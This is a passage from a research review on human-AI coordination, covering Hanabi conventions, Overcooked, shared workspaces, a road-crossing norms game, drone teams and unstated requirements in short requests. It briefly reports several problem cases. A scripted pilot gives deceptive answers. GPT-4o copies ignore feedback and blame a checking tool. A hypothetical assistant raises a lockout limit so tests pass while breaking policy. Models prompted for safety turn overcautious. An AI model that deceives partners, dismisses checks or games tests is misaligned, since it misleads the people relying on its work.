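The algorithm has to know these relabellings in advance. That is easy in Hanabi, where the colours are interchangeable. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that in the cooking game Overcooked, the relabellings depend on the kitchen, because up and down are interchangeable only if the layout is symmetrical.

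Other-Play also provides no way to choose between equally good strategies that can't be turned into each other by relabelling. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses this problem with a two-stage game that has two levers. If both players pull the same lever in the first stage, they could both stay with it or both switch in the second. Either plan works if they share it, but separately trained agents may learn different ones.

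Finally, Other-Play assumes that the partner reasons in the same way. A person who always pulls lever 3 will earn nothing with an Other-Play agent.

### What a hint says and what players read into it

In Hanabi, players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and the game ends when it has lost three. A perfect score is 25.

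Suppose that at the start of a game Ann tells Bob that one of his cards is green. The deck has ten green cards: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Only a 1 can start the stack. If Bob sees no green cards in Ann's hand, her hint, taken literally, means his card has a 30% chance of being playable, so he should keep it. But if they share a convention that naming a colour means "play this card", he should play it.

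*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) used this kind of calculation to measure how much players learn from hints beyond their literal content. For each card someone played, it calculated the chance of failure from the hints and visible cards alone, then compared that with how often such plays failed. The AI partners were three hand-written agents from a 2017 study. Two of them, Full and Intentional, chose hints by reasoning about what they wanted the person to do. The third, Outer, just gave informative hints.

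| Partner | Expected failures, read literally | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |

The human pairs came from an online community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so they probably show more convention use than casual players would. A different group played with the AI agents, but many played with more than one, and the same people did better with Full and Intentional than with Outer. A partner who tends to hint playable cards would also lower the failure rate, even without a shared convention.

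Players occasionally played a card that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 22% of the time in human pairs, far below the expected 69%, but 84% of the time with AI partners, above the expected 72%. Some people may have read meaning into the agents' hints that was not there.

Self-play agents from different training runs misread one another in the same way. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with an algorithm that was then among the best for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", which its partner took to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, combined with an extra training task that made agents rely more on facts about the cards, raised the average score between agents from different runs to 22.07.

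Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Its conventions were therefore fairly stable across training runs but still made little sense to people.

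Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a new partner leads a self-play agent into situations it never met in training, where it may play badly even if it understands every hint.

### Taking hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to stop agents from learning such codes. The agent interprets every past move as if players had chosen it at random, but expects future moves to follow the strategy it is learning.

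Suppose Ann is nine times as likely to hint the colour of a playable card as that of an unplayable one. After her green hint, Bob's probability that the card is playable should rise from 0.3 to (0.3 × 9) / (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1), or 0.79. An off-belief agent always interprets a hint as if it came from a random player, who would be equally likely to hint either kind of card, so the 9 becomes a 1 and the probability stays at 0.3.

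The agent could still pick up a code if it noticed that playing green cards tended to pay off. To prevent this, the training program does the following:

1. It generates a hand that fits the literal content of the hints, as if all the earlier moves had been random.
2. It puts that hand in place of the real one and simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply.
3. It rewards the agent according to what happens in the simulation.

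In these simulated hands, the green card is playable only three times in ten, regardless of how Ann actually chose her hint, so the agent gains nothing by acting on a code. It still learns to give useful hints, because its partner can act on the facts they contain.

In one small game, one player sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and the other has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can turn on a light at no penalty, or take a 5-point penalty to remove a barrier so that the other can see the pet. Self-play agents used the light, but it meant "cat" in some training runs and "dog" in others, so agents paired from different runs either won 10 or lost 10. Off-belief agents removed the barrier and always ended with 5, though they would have had 10 if they had been able to agree on what the light meant.

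In Hanabi, agents trained with the first level of off-belief learning scored 20.92 when paired with copies of themselves and 20.85 when paired with agents from other training runs. They had enough information to identify both the colour and the number of the card they played more than 60% of the time.

Researchers can add inferences back one level at a time. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, so it can assume its partner was trying to share useful facts. Level-4 agents scored 24.10 with copies of themselves and 23.76 with unfamiliar partners. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, found that level-5 agents often played a card as soon as their partner named its colour. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, 41.1% of those plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did.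 The agents had learned a rule much like the one Ann and Bob needed for the green card.

They hardly ever used the *finesse*, another convention that the online community teaches. In a finesse, a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another from an agreed position in the hand. When people played a card with no hint on it straight after a colour hint to another card, the play failed only 5.7% of the time, although the literal chance of failure was 69.6%. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents whose reasoning starts from a random player may be unable to express such a hint, however many levels of reasoning researchers add.

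Off-belief agents also do worse with partners who rely on a convention the agents haven't learned. The level-4 agents averaged 14.46 points with a bot that used number hints to signal which card to play. An Other-Play agent averaged 22.81 with the same bot, but both came from the same set of Other-Play training runs. With a bot that imitated human games, off-belief agents did better, scoring 16.76 to the Other-Play agent's 8.55.

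### Two cooks in a small kitchen

People can fail to coordinate with an agent even in a game that doesn't involve hints. In Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup for 20 points. They have to divide up these jobs and avoid blocking each other.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others within a population of agents. They also recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, trained a program to imitate them, and then trained another agent to cook with that imitation. They first tested the agents with a second imitation, made from separate recordings. The self-play agents scored far lower with this partner than with their own copies, and struggled to match a plain imitation of a person.

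Next, 60 people recruited online each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a model of people scored highest in three kitchens and did about as well as the best of the rest in the other two.

In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. When its human partner started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would circle in the same direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The agent that had learned from people used both pots and often adapted to the route its partner chose.

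The difference between agents was smaller with real people than with the imitation, perhaps because people adapted. For example, they learned which path a self-play agent kept taking and stayed out of its way.

The agent may have benefited from practising with a less predictable partner, whether or not that partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because the population-trained agents had also practised with varied partners and still did badly. But later work suggests that variety can help when the partners follow deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with such partners. In a study with 25 people, it was the only agent tested in the ring-shaped kitchen to beat the average score people got with an expert human partner.

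Even a varied set of training partners may not include one with a particular person's preferences. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person was collecting only tomatoes for tomato soup. An agent that had trained with many self-play partners kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless.

Overcooked scores can also hide poor coordination. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people improved from game to game while human-AI pairs stayed at about the same level, because a capable agent could do most of the cooking alone.

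### Test partners made from human games

Hanabi is a better test in this respect, since nobody can see their own cards. But testing every new agent with people is slow and expensive. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built standard partners from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. All the players drew on conventions from a community called the H-Group, though they mixed and adapted them.

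The researchers first trained programs to imitate the recorded moves. These imitations broke down in unfamiliar situations, and the three-player versions lost all their lives in most games. The researchers then improved the programs through self-play, penalizing them for departing from the imitation. The final two-player versions hardly ever lost all their lives and still predicted the exact move a person made 63% of the time.

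Other researchers can't download these partners, but they can test an agent with them in 1,000 games. They get 3,079 of the human games to develop their agents, including 1,858 two-player games. The table shows the average scores from 2025.

| Agent | Human games it learned from | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Practised with an imitation of people | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
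| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a penalty for moving away from imitation | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with conventions in the prompt | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation alone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Practised with an imitation of people | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

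The test partners themselves scored 22.76 with two players and 20.86 with three. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each condition and scored zero in at least half of its two-player games.

With two players, an agent that used no human games beat every agent that learned from the released games. Practising with an imitation of human players worked best only when the imitation was built from the full collection of games. Even that result is somewhat inflated, because the test partners were built from the same collection. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested these partners with real people, so the scores measure how well agents play with a careful imitation of one community.

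### Language models that can read the conventions

Most people who join a Hanabi group learn its conventions from another player or a written guide, not from thousands of recorded games. Language models can also learn from explanations and guides, and may already know some of the conventions from their training data.

Models that haven't agreed on a set of conventions can still misread each other. Hayler and colleagues describe a small Hanabi game from 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro hinted that two cards were 1s, one of which it had hinted before. The hint was meant to get GPT-5.2 to play the newly hinted card. GPT-5.2 played the older one, a duplicate of a card already on the table, when the pair had only one life. Its rule of playing the oldest hinted card was reasonable, but the two models had never agreed on it.

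In late November 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reported tests of newer models. The models had up to two hours to write a program that plays Hanabi and improve it by having it play with copies of itself. In one condition, they also received the H-Group's beginner guide. The researchers then tested the programs with bots from the 2025 challenge and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which strictly follows the beginner conventions.

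| Agent | With bots that imitate people | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the guide | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with the guide | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Self-play guided by Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.98 | 21.69 |

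Off-belief learning did well with the bots that imitate people but very badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. Those imitation bots learned from players with varied styles, which may have made them better able to play with a partner that takes hints literally.

The guide raised both models' scores with the Will-Hanabi bot to almost 21.05, the bot's score with a copy of itself. Their scores with the imitations changed little, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell slightly. A beginner guide is enough for playing with a partner who follows it exactly, but it may not cover everything experienced players do.

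For the last two rows, the researchers trained a neural network by self-play and rewarded it for making the same moves as the model's program. Self-play made the network a stronger player than the program, and the reward kept its conventions close to human ones. The network did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself.

These tests used bots in place of people, and the researchers caution against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

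### Which remedy should win, and when

An agent can learn its partner's conventions from data, avoid arbitrary conventions, or adapt to the partner during play. The best choice depends on what the agent knows and how long the game lasts, as in the lever example.

Suppose records show that half of all people pull lever 3 and 30% pull the odd lever. An agent with these records can expect 0.5 points from lever 3 and 0.27 (0.3 × 0.9) from the odd one, so it should pull lever 3. Without records, it should pull the odd lever, as long as its partner is likely to reason the same way.

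If the game repeats and the agent can see which lever its partner pulled, it can copy that choice. With someone who always pulls lever 3, an agent that starts on a random one of the nine levers expects 0.11 points in the first round and 1 in every later round. After nine rounds that comes to 8.11 points, just ahead of the 8.1 that two agents would earn by always pulling the odd lever. But if both players copy each other, they will swap levers every round and never match, so one of them has to keep pulling the same lever.

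Learning from data should therefore work better when the partner belongs to a community with settled conventions and the agent has either very many examples or a good written guide. The 1,858 games in the Hanabi challenge weren't enough to beat an agent that used none of them. The agent also has to learn the conventions its partner uses. A partner who has never heard of the finesse will think the hint is only about the card it points to.

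Avoiding arbitrary conventions makes most sense when an agent first meets a partner it knows little about, especially if a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. The agent loses some efficiency, like the players who gave up 5 points to remove the barrier, but it doesn't depend on a code the partner may not know.

An agent needs time and visible behaviour to adapt to a partner's conventions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used Overcooked games several times longer than those in many earlier studies, partly to compare how well agents adapted within a game. Some of the newer Overcooked kitchens require partners to settle on a convention while they play. In the 2026 tests, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 had written separately averaged 172 and 218 points when playing together in two such kitchens, while none of the older methods in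 the main comparison averaged more than 23.

How much the agent's mistakes set it back while it is learning also matters. Two cooks who collide lose a moment and can try again, but in Hanabi, playing a third wrong card ends the game.

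## What must partners see and expect of each other while they work?

Partners who share names and conventions can still fail if they lose track of the work. They need to see what has changed, agree on who goes first when they can't both go at once, and pass on information while it is still useful. When people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, they succeeded more often if the partner giving instructions could see the other's progress. In a road-crossing game, an AI system that followed human habits of giving way scored better with people than people did with each other.

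### Seeing the same workspace

Early research on remote work assumed that people needed to see each other's faces. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) notes that many experiments failed to support this, and that researchers then began studying the value of seeing the work.

The same three psychologists had been studying this with a puzzle in which one person, the Helper, knew the finished layout and told another, the Worker, how to arrange the pieces on a screen. *The use of visual information in shared visual spaces* (2002) reported that pairs worked faster and better when both could see the work area, and that a delay in updating the picture reduced the benefit. In *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004) found that a shared view also made the pairs' language more efficient.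 A Helper who can see the pieces can ask for "the one on the left" instead of describing its stripes and boxes.

A shared view helps in two ways. Suppose a teacher is looking over a student's shoulder. If she sees that he has finished the first stage of a problem, she can tell him how to start the second. Psychologists call her knowledge of the task's progress "situation awareness". The view also helps with grounding, because his work is evidence of what he understood. If his calculations show that he misunderstood her, she can explain again.

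Grounding and awareness go together in most real work, so Gergle and colleagues ran three experiments to separate them. Delaying the picture harmed both. Rotating the Helper's view, so that the partners saw the work area from different angles, disrupted grounding but not awareness. The Helper could still see that the Worker had placed a piece, but "on the left" no longer meant the same thing to both of them. Shrinking the area that both could see disrupted awareness. The researchers concluded that a shared view supports each process independently.

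When each partner knows what the other can see, actions can replace words. A Worker shows that he understood by putting the right piece in the right place, and hesitation is a sign that he may not have. Gergle and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs with a shared view spent about 15% less time checking that they had understood each other.

Partners can coordinate even when their views differ. Two fighter pilots can converge on the same aircraft when one sees it through the window and the other on radar. But if only the first can tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, they may disagree about whether to attack.

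### Solving puzzles with GPT-4.1

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) gave a similar puzzle to 40 people in the United Kingdom, each paired with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The Worker had to find the target pattern's four pieces among 24, some of which looked alike. GPT-4.1 was the Helper in half the pairs and the Worker in the rest. The partners communicated by text. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements.

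Pairs with a shared view matched the target exactly in more cases than pairs without one, and the difference was larger than chance would likely produce. The two groups used about the same number of words. Neither group became more accurate from puzzle to puzzle, although both kept using the same pieces.

In earlier studies, human pairs who lost their shared view made up for it by describing pieces in more detail, asking more questions and confirming more often. But in the GPT-4.1 pairs, clarifying questions and corrections were less common without a shared view. Judging from the chat logs, this may be because GPT-4.1 didn't try to find out what it couldn't see. When one person asked whether a piece was right, it replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece instead of asking the person to describe what was there. Human Workers with a shared view also asked fewer questions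 over time, and Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people gave up asking because GPT-4.1 didn't build on their questions.

This makes it harder to interpret a fall in the number of words, because partners may say less when they understand each other or when they have stopped checking whether they do. With a shared view, human Helpers wrote less from one puzzle to the next, as directors do in the tangram task. Without a shared view, GPT-4.1 also wrote less as the Helper, but the pairs didn't get better at the puzzles. Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of checking.

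A shared view let Helpers catch mistakes, but GPT-4.1 didn't always learn from the corrections. One person asked it to add "the cream piece with horizontal lines" and then had to tell it to rotate the piece 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person used the same words, and GPT-4.1 again placed the piece the wrong way round. A human Worker might have realised after the first correction that "horizontal" described how the piece should look on the board.

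GPT-4.1 also kept using long descriptions like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough. Most of the phrases for pieces in the chats came from GPT-4.1 alone, and the number of phrases that both partners used fell over time.

Some people did adopt GPT-4.1's habit of referring to pieces by number. As the Worker, GPT-4.1 moved pieces by writing code that used these numbers, and it mentioned them in its messages. These people then began to give instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers were quick to type and hard to misinterpret, but people had to remember them or ask for a list. GPT-4.1 kept using full descriptions alongside the numbers, so its partners had no less to read.

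Poelitz and colleagues stress that these results are specific to GPT-4.1, and the results may also partly reflect the set-up. The study included no human pairs, so the comparison relies on earlier experiments, many of which used speech. People may ask fewer questions when they have to type. With only 20 pairs in each group, the researchers could also have missed a moderate difference in the number of words. The Helper saw a new snapshot only when the Worker sent a message, so the view was more like the delayed one in the human studies than the immediate one.

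### Who goes first?

Partners sometimes fail to coordinate even when both can see the problem. A driver and a pedestrian who reach a junction at the same moment have no time to discuss who will give way, so they need to have the same expectation about it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, studied this with a simple computer game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both move along straight paths toward the same crossing point. They can change speed but can't steer. A round lasts about six seconds. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for every moment spent changing speed. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, both lose all their points, and the vehicle loses a further 100 and the pedestrian a further 150.

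The researchers recruited 96 people in groups of three. In each round, two members of each group played each other while the third played a simple program, and nobody knew which partner they had. This produced 3,456 rounds between two people. In the best rounds, one player kept a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In worse rounds, both sped up, and then either one gave way or both slowed down. In collisions, neither gave way.

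Yang and colleagues identified three principles by comparing the good rounds with the bad ones.

The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. The researchers trained a neural network on the human games to estimate, at each moment, the probability that the pedestrian would cross first, that the vehicle would, or that they would collide. They then measured the uncertainty with entropy:

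entropy = −(sum over the three outcomes of p × log₂ p)

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, it is 0.57. In the best rounds the entropy fell quickly, and in collisions it stayed high until late.

The second principle, "value alignment", is that one player should claim priority and the other should yield. For each player, the researchers calculated an angle:

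angle = arctan(reward to the other player ÷ reward to oneself)

An angle of 0° means complete selfishness, and 90° means complete altruism. If one player's ratio is 1/3 and the other's is 3, their angles are 18° and 72°, which add up to 90°. If both ratios are 1/3, the sum is 37°. In good rounds, the sum quickly approached 90°. It stayed lower when both players raced ahead and went higher when both held back.

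The name overstates what the researchers measured. They calculated both rewards from the players' speeds, so a pedestrian who brakes for fear of losing 150 points looks just as altruistic as one who brakes out of kindness. The measure shows that the players' actions fitted together, but not what the players valued.

The third principle is that players should recognise who has the advantage. When Yang and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds, the player who was closer or faster usually crossed first. When the starting conditions were equal, the vehicle went first more often, which the researchers attribute to its smaller penalty for a collision.

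### Testing the principles with AI systems

The researchers tested five fairly small language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. The models were too slow to play live, so each one replaced a human player at 6,924 points in the recorded games. It played for two seconds while the other player's recording continued. The neural network estimated the chance of a collision and the chance that the model would cross first.

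When the prompt only described the task, none of the five models balanced safety and speed well. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a higher collision risk than people but were no more likely to cross first. Doubao had a higher collision risk and was also more likely to cross first. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but too hesitant. Asking the models to work out the other player's intentions didn't significantly reduce the collision risk, and telling them to put safety first made them overcautious.

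Adding the three principles to the prompt helped all five models. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama then had a lower collision risk than people and crossed first about as often. Doubao crossed first more often than people did, without adding to the risk. GPT-5.4-Mini was still hesitant, but less so than with the other prompts.

Since the recorded players couldn't react, the researchers also ran a live test. They trained small, fast neural networks to copy DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices under each prompt, then had 24 new people play 72 rounds each against them. The combined score with the principles network was nearly four times the score with the network trained on the task description alone, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. The table gives approximate points per round, calculated from Yang and colleagues' reported ratios and the average of 68 points that people earned with the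 principles network.

| What the prompt added to the task description | Network | Human partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Work out the other player's intentions | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Put avoiding collisions first | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| The three principles | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| Two people playing each other | 42 | 42 | 84 |

Most of the improvement over human pairs came with a much simpler instruction, to avoid collisions. The principles added another 12%. Under both prompts, the person earned more than the network, probably because the network let people go first more than half the time. The network that tried to work out intentions earned more than a typical person, but its partners earned less.

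In simulated games between programs, networks trained to imitate the human recordings scored lower than the one trained with the principles. A network trained only on the best human rounds did worse than those also trained on poor ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that it never learned to recover from a bad start.

The third principle made little difference with recorded people, but it was essential when a network played with a copy of itself. Two copies that ignore their different positions tend to make the same choice, so both go or both wait. If they consider who is closer, one can go and the other can yield.

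### Would the principles work elsewhere?

Yang and colleagues derived their method's principles from one game and tested them in the same game, which had two players, one crossing point and no way to wave, make eye contact or step aside. The tests so far don't show that the method would be useful for delivery robots or for AI agents working with human operators, although the researchers expect it to be.

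Making your intentions clear early seems the practice most likely to carry over to other situations. It should help whenever two parties want the same space or tool, whoever goes first. The rule that one should claim priority while the other yields applies to fewer situations. It doesn't suit two people carrying a table, for example, because they need to move at the same speed.

The third principle depends most on local rules. According to the models' prompt, the vehicle should be somewhat bolder because it would lose less in a collision. Many countries require drivers to stop for people at marked crossings, so a car that followed the game's rule there would break the law. The principle could still be useful if "advantage" included legal priority, but someone would have to tell the AI system the local rules.

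People may also behave differently when they know their partner is a machine. The players in the live test believed they might be facing another person, and the high scores depended on people giving way some of the time. A pedestrian who knows that a driverless car will always stop has less reason to wait for it.

### Telling a partner before they ask

Seeing the task also lets people prepare for what their partner will need. Gergle and colleagues describe a nurse who sees a surgeon nick an artery and has the materials to close it ready before the surgeon asks. When only one partner can see a change in the task, that partner has to mention it.

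Researchers studying teams call it pushing information when someone shares it without being asked, and pulling when someone has to ask for it. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) studied pushing in a simulated drone. A navigator, a pilot and a photographer communicated by text to photograph targets during 40-minute missions. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. Each had different information, so the team lost time whenever someone had to ask for it.

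The researchers compared three types of team, with ten teams of each. In one, the pilot was a program built with ACT-R, a system for modelling human thought. In another, the pilot was a person as new to the task as their teammates. In the third, an experimenter acted as an expert pilot, following a script to request and pass on information at the right moments.

| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
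|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Teams with a synthetic pilot scored about as well overall as teams with a novice pilot, and the 44-point difference could be chance. But the synthetic-pilot teams handled each target less efficiently, gave fewer updates and had to repeat requests more often. Their scores fell between the first mission and the last, while the scores of teams with an expert pilot rose.

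Cooke and colleagues concluded that teams with a synthetic pilot relied more on asking for information (pulling) than on offering it (pushing), and that their coordination didn't mature. The low number of updates supports this better than the number of questions. Novice teams' questions about one another's status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, presumably because people learned to offer the information. Teams with the synthetic pilot showed no such learning, staying between 5 and 6, but they also asked fewer questions than the other teams throughout. One reason may be that the synthetic pilot struggled with ordinary language, so the researchers gave its teammates a template for writing to it.

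The program also stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers had to estimate those scores. The program predates today's language models, so we can learn little about them from its failures. The experiment still shows how much one well-timed teammate can help, although the expert was also better at flying the drone.

An earlier experiment in the same report helps show whether people act differently just because they believe a teammate is a machine. All 20 teams had a human pilot, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. The two groups had almost identical team scores, 256 and 259. Those told that the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly as a teammate. They also made more suggestions, 696 compared with 511, which Cooke and colleagues took as a wish for more control, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The belief alone had little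 effect on performance, so the problems with the real program probably came from how it behaved.

Bhatti, Demir and colleagues used the same kind of task in a later experiment, described in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*. They told 30 pairs of people that their pilot was an AI system, but it was actually an experimenter following a script, who answered questions and volunteered no information. The navigators still sent the pilot more unrequested information than anyone else received, especially when equipment failed. People may therefore keep anticipating a partner's needs even when the partner volunteers nothing in return, at least when the partner can't do its job otherwise.

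Volunteering information was associated with greater trust between the two people, but not with greater trust in the pilot. The experiment can't show whether the pilot's silence lowered their trust in it, because the pilot also malfunctioned by design. In one failure, it flew the drone to an enemy location while giving deceptive answers, which would have lowered trust however much it communicated.

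### Does interaction matter more than shared knowledge?

Cooke concludes from years of such experiments that a team's thinking takes place in the interaction between its members, a theory she calls interactive team cognition. If members have all the necessary knowledge between them but don't exchange it properly, they will probably fail. Researchers who want to know how well a team is working should therefore study its communication before they test what each member knows.

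The experiment with the supposedly synthetic pilot provides some support. The researchers measured shared knowledge by asking team members how closely related pairs of terms were, such as altitude and fuel, and comparing their answers. The average teamwork rating rose from about 1.7 in the first mission to 3.1 in the last, but the members' answers did not become significantly more alike or more accurate.

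However, the test may have missed the knowledge that mattered. A navigator can learn that the photographer always needs the next target's details a minute early without changing her mind about how altitude relates to fuel. Bhatti and colleagues attribute pushing to this kind of shared understanding. The expert pilot's script also contained it, because its writer had to know who would need what and when.

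The puzzle study supports both sides. Pairs with a shared view did better without exchanging more words, so the Helper's knowledge of the board mattered. But the Helper got that knowledge from the Worker's moves, which are also a form of interaction. Pairs without the view could have described the board to each other, but Poelitz and colleagues found that they interacted less.

The road-crossing game is harder to reconcile with a strong version of Cooke's theory. The players couldn't talk, and each round lasted about six seconds. Giving a model three principles in advance improved the results for both sides without requiring the people to learn anything new. The model still had to respond to each partner's speed, but information about what people expected helped it choose the right response.

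The most direct test would separate partners who lack a fact from partners who have it and don't pass it on. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) comes close. It analyses 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on four tasks. The pairs succeeded 73% of the time when both saw the same grid, but only 34% when one had to describe abstract symbols whose order the other couldn't see. Other things mattered besides a shared view, since pairs who saw different versions of a scene and had to find what was missing succeeded 80% of the time.

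Some failures happened because the models ignored feedback, not because they lacked information. In one grid game, a checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both copies of the model declared that the grids matched and blamed the tool. The models failed to use feedback in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. When Hernandez and Wilson told the models to check their assumptions, respond to all feedback and describe things precisely, the average success rate rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, although the models could see no more than before.

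This fits Cooke's view that better interaction can help a team whose information stays the same. But the categories Hernandez and Wilson used for failures don't distinguish a copy that didn't know something from one that knew it but didn't share it. GPT-4o also identified the failures itself, so it may have missed some of the mistakes it tends to make.

The experiments suggest that what partners must see and expect of each other depends partly on how much time they have. A drone team with 40 minutes can discover what a teammate needs and start offering it, as the better teams did. A driver and a pedestrian have to rely much more on what each already expects the other to do.

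## Which background information helps an assistant act on a short request?

People who give an assistant a short request expect it to know, or find out, what they left unsaid. Suppose a developer types "fix the login bug" because some customers can't get into their accounts. The assistant finds that the program locks an account after five wrong passwords, so it raises the limit to fifty, and all the tests pass. But the company has promised its insurer to lock accounts after five failed attempts, and the actual bug was that the program never reset its count of wrong passwords after a successful login.

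*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how a code change can follow the request, match the style of the surrounding code and pass the available tests, yet break a rule that nobody has written down.

The table separates what the assistant might need to know.

| Kind of information | In the login request | Where the assistant might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Customers need to get in today | The bug report, or earlier talk |
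| Standards for the result | The limit of five has to stay | A security policy, if someone wrote one |
| The project's habits | Every fix comes with a test and a note in the list of changes | A guide for contributors, or past changes |
| The person's preferences | She likes small changes and short explanations | Earlier sessions |
| Limits of permission | It may edit code but not unlock customers' accounts | Her instructions, or the system's settings |

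Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes what a person wants from a particular exchange (immediate desires), the deeper aim behind the request (final goals) and the unstated standards that an answer should meet. For example, someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. It need not fix them, and knowing the person's final goal does not necessarily give it permission to do so. The person probably also wants Claude to stay in the programming language they are already using.

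### What models do without being told

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They tested models on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each task had 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated ten of these, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

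In tests of Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases, where a case is one combination of requirement, model and prompt. On average, the models were 22.6% less accurate on a requirement when the prompt left it out.

The models did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary, where they reached the 98% mark in 70.7% of cases. For requirements that applied only in certain situations, such as including a weather warning for some trips, they reached it in 22.9% of cases. This difference makes sense if models learn their defaults from what people usually want, since most readers like a summary.

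These defaults were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements the prompt stated, results for unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as for stated ones. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim, so a developer who relied on that default could lose it without being told.

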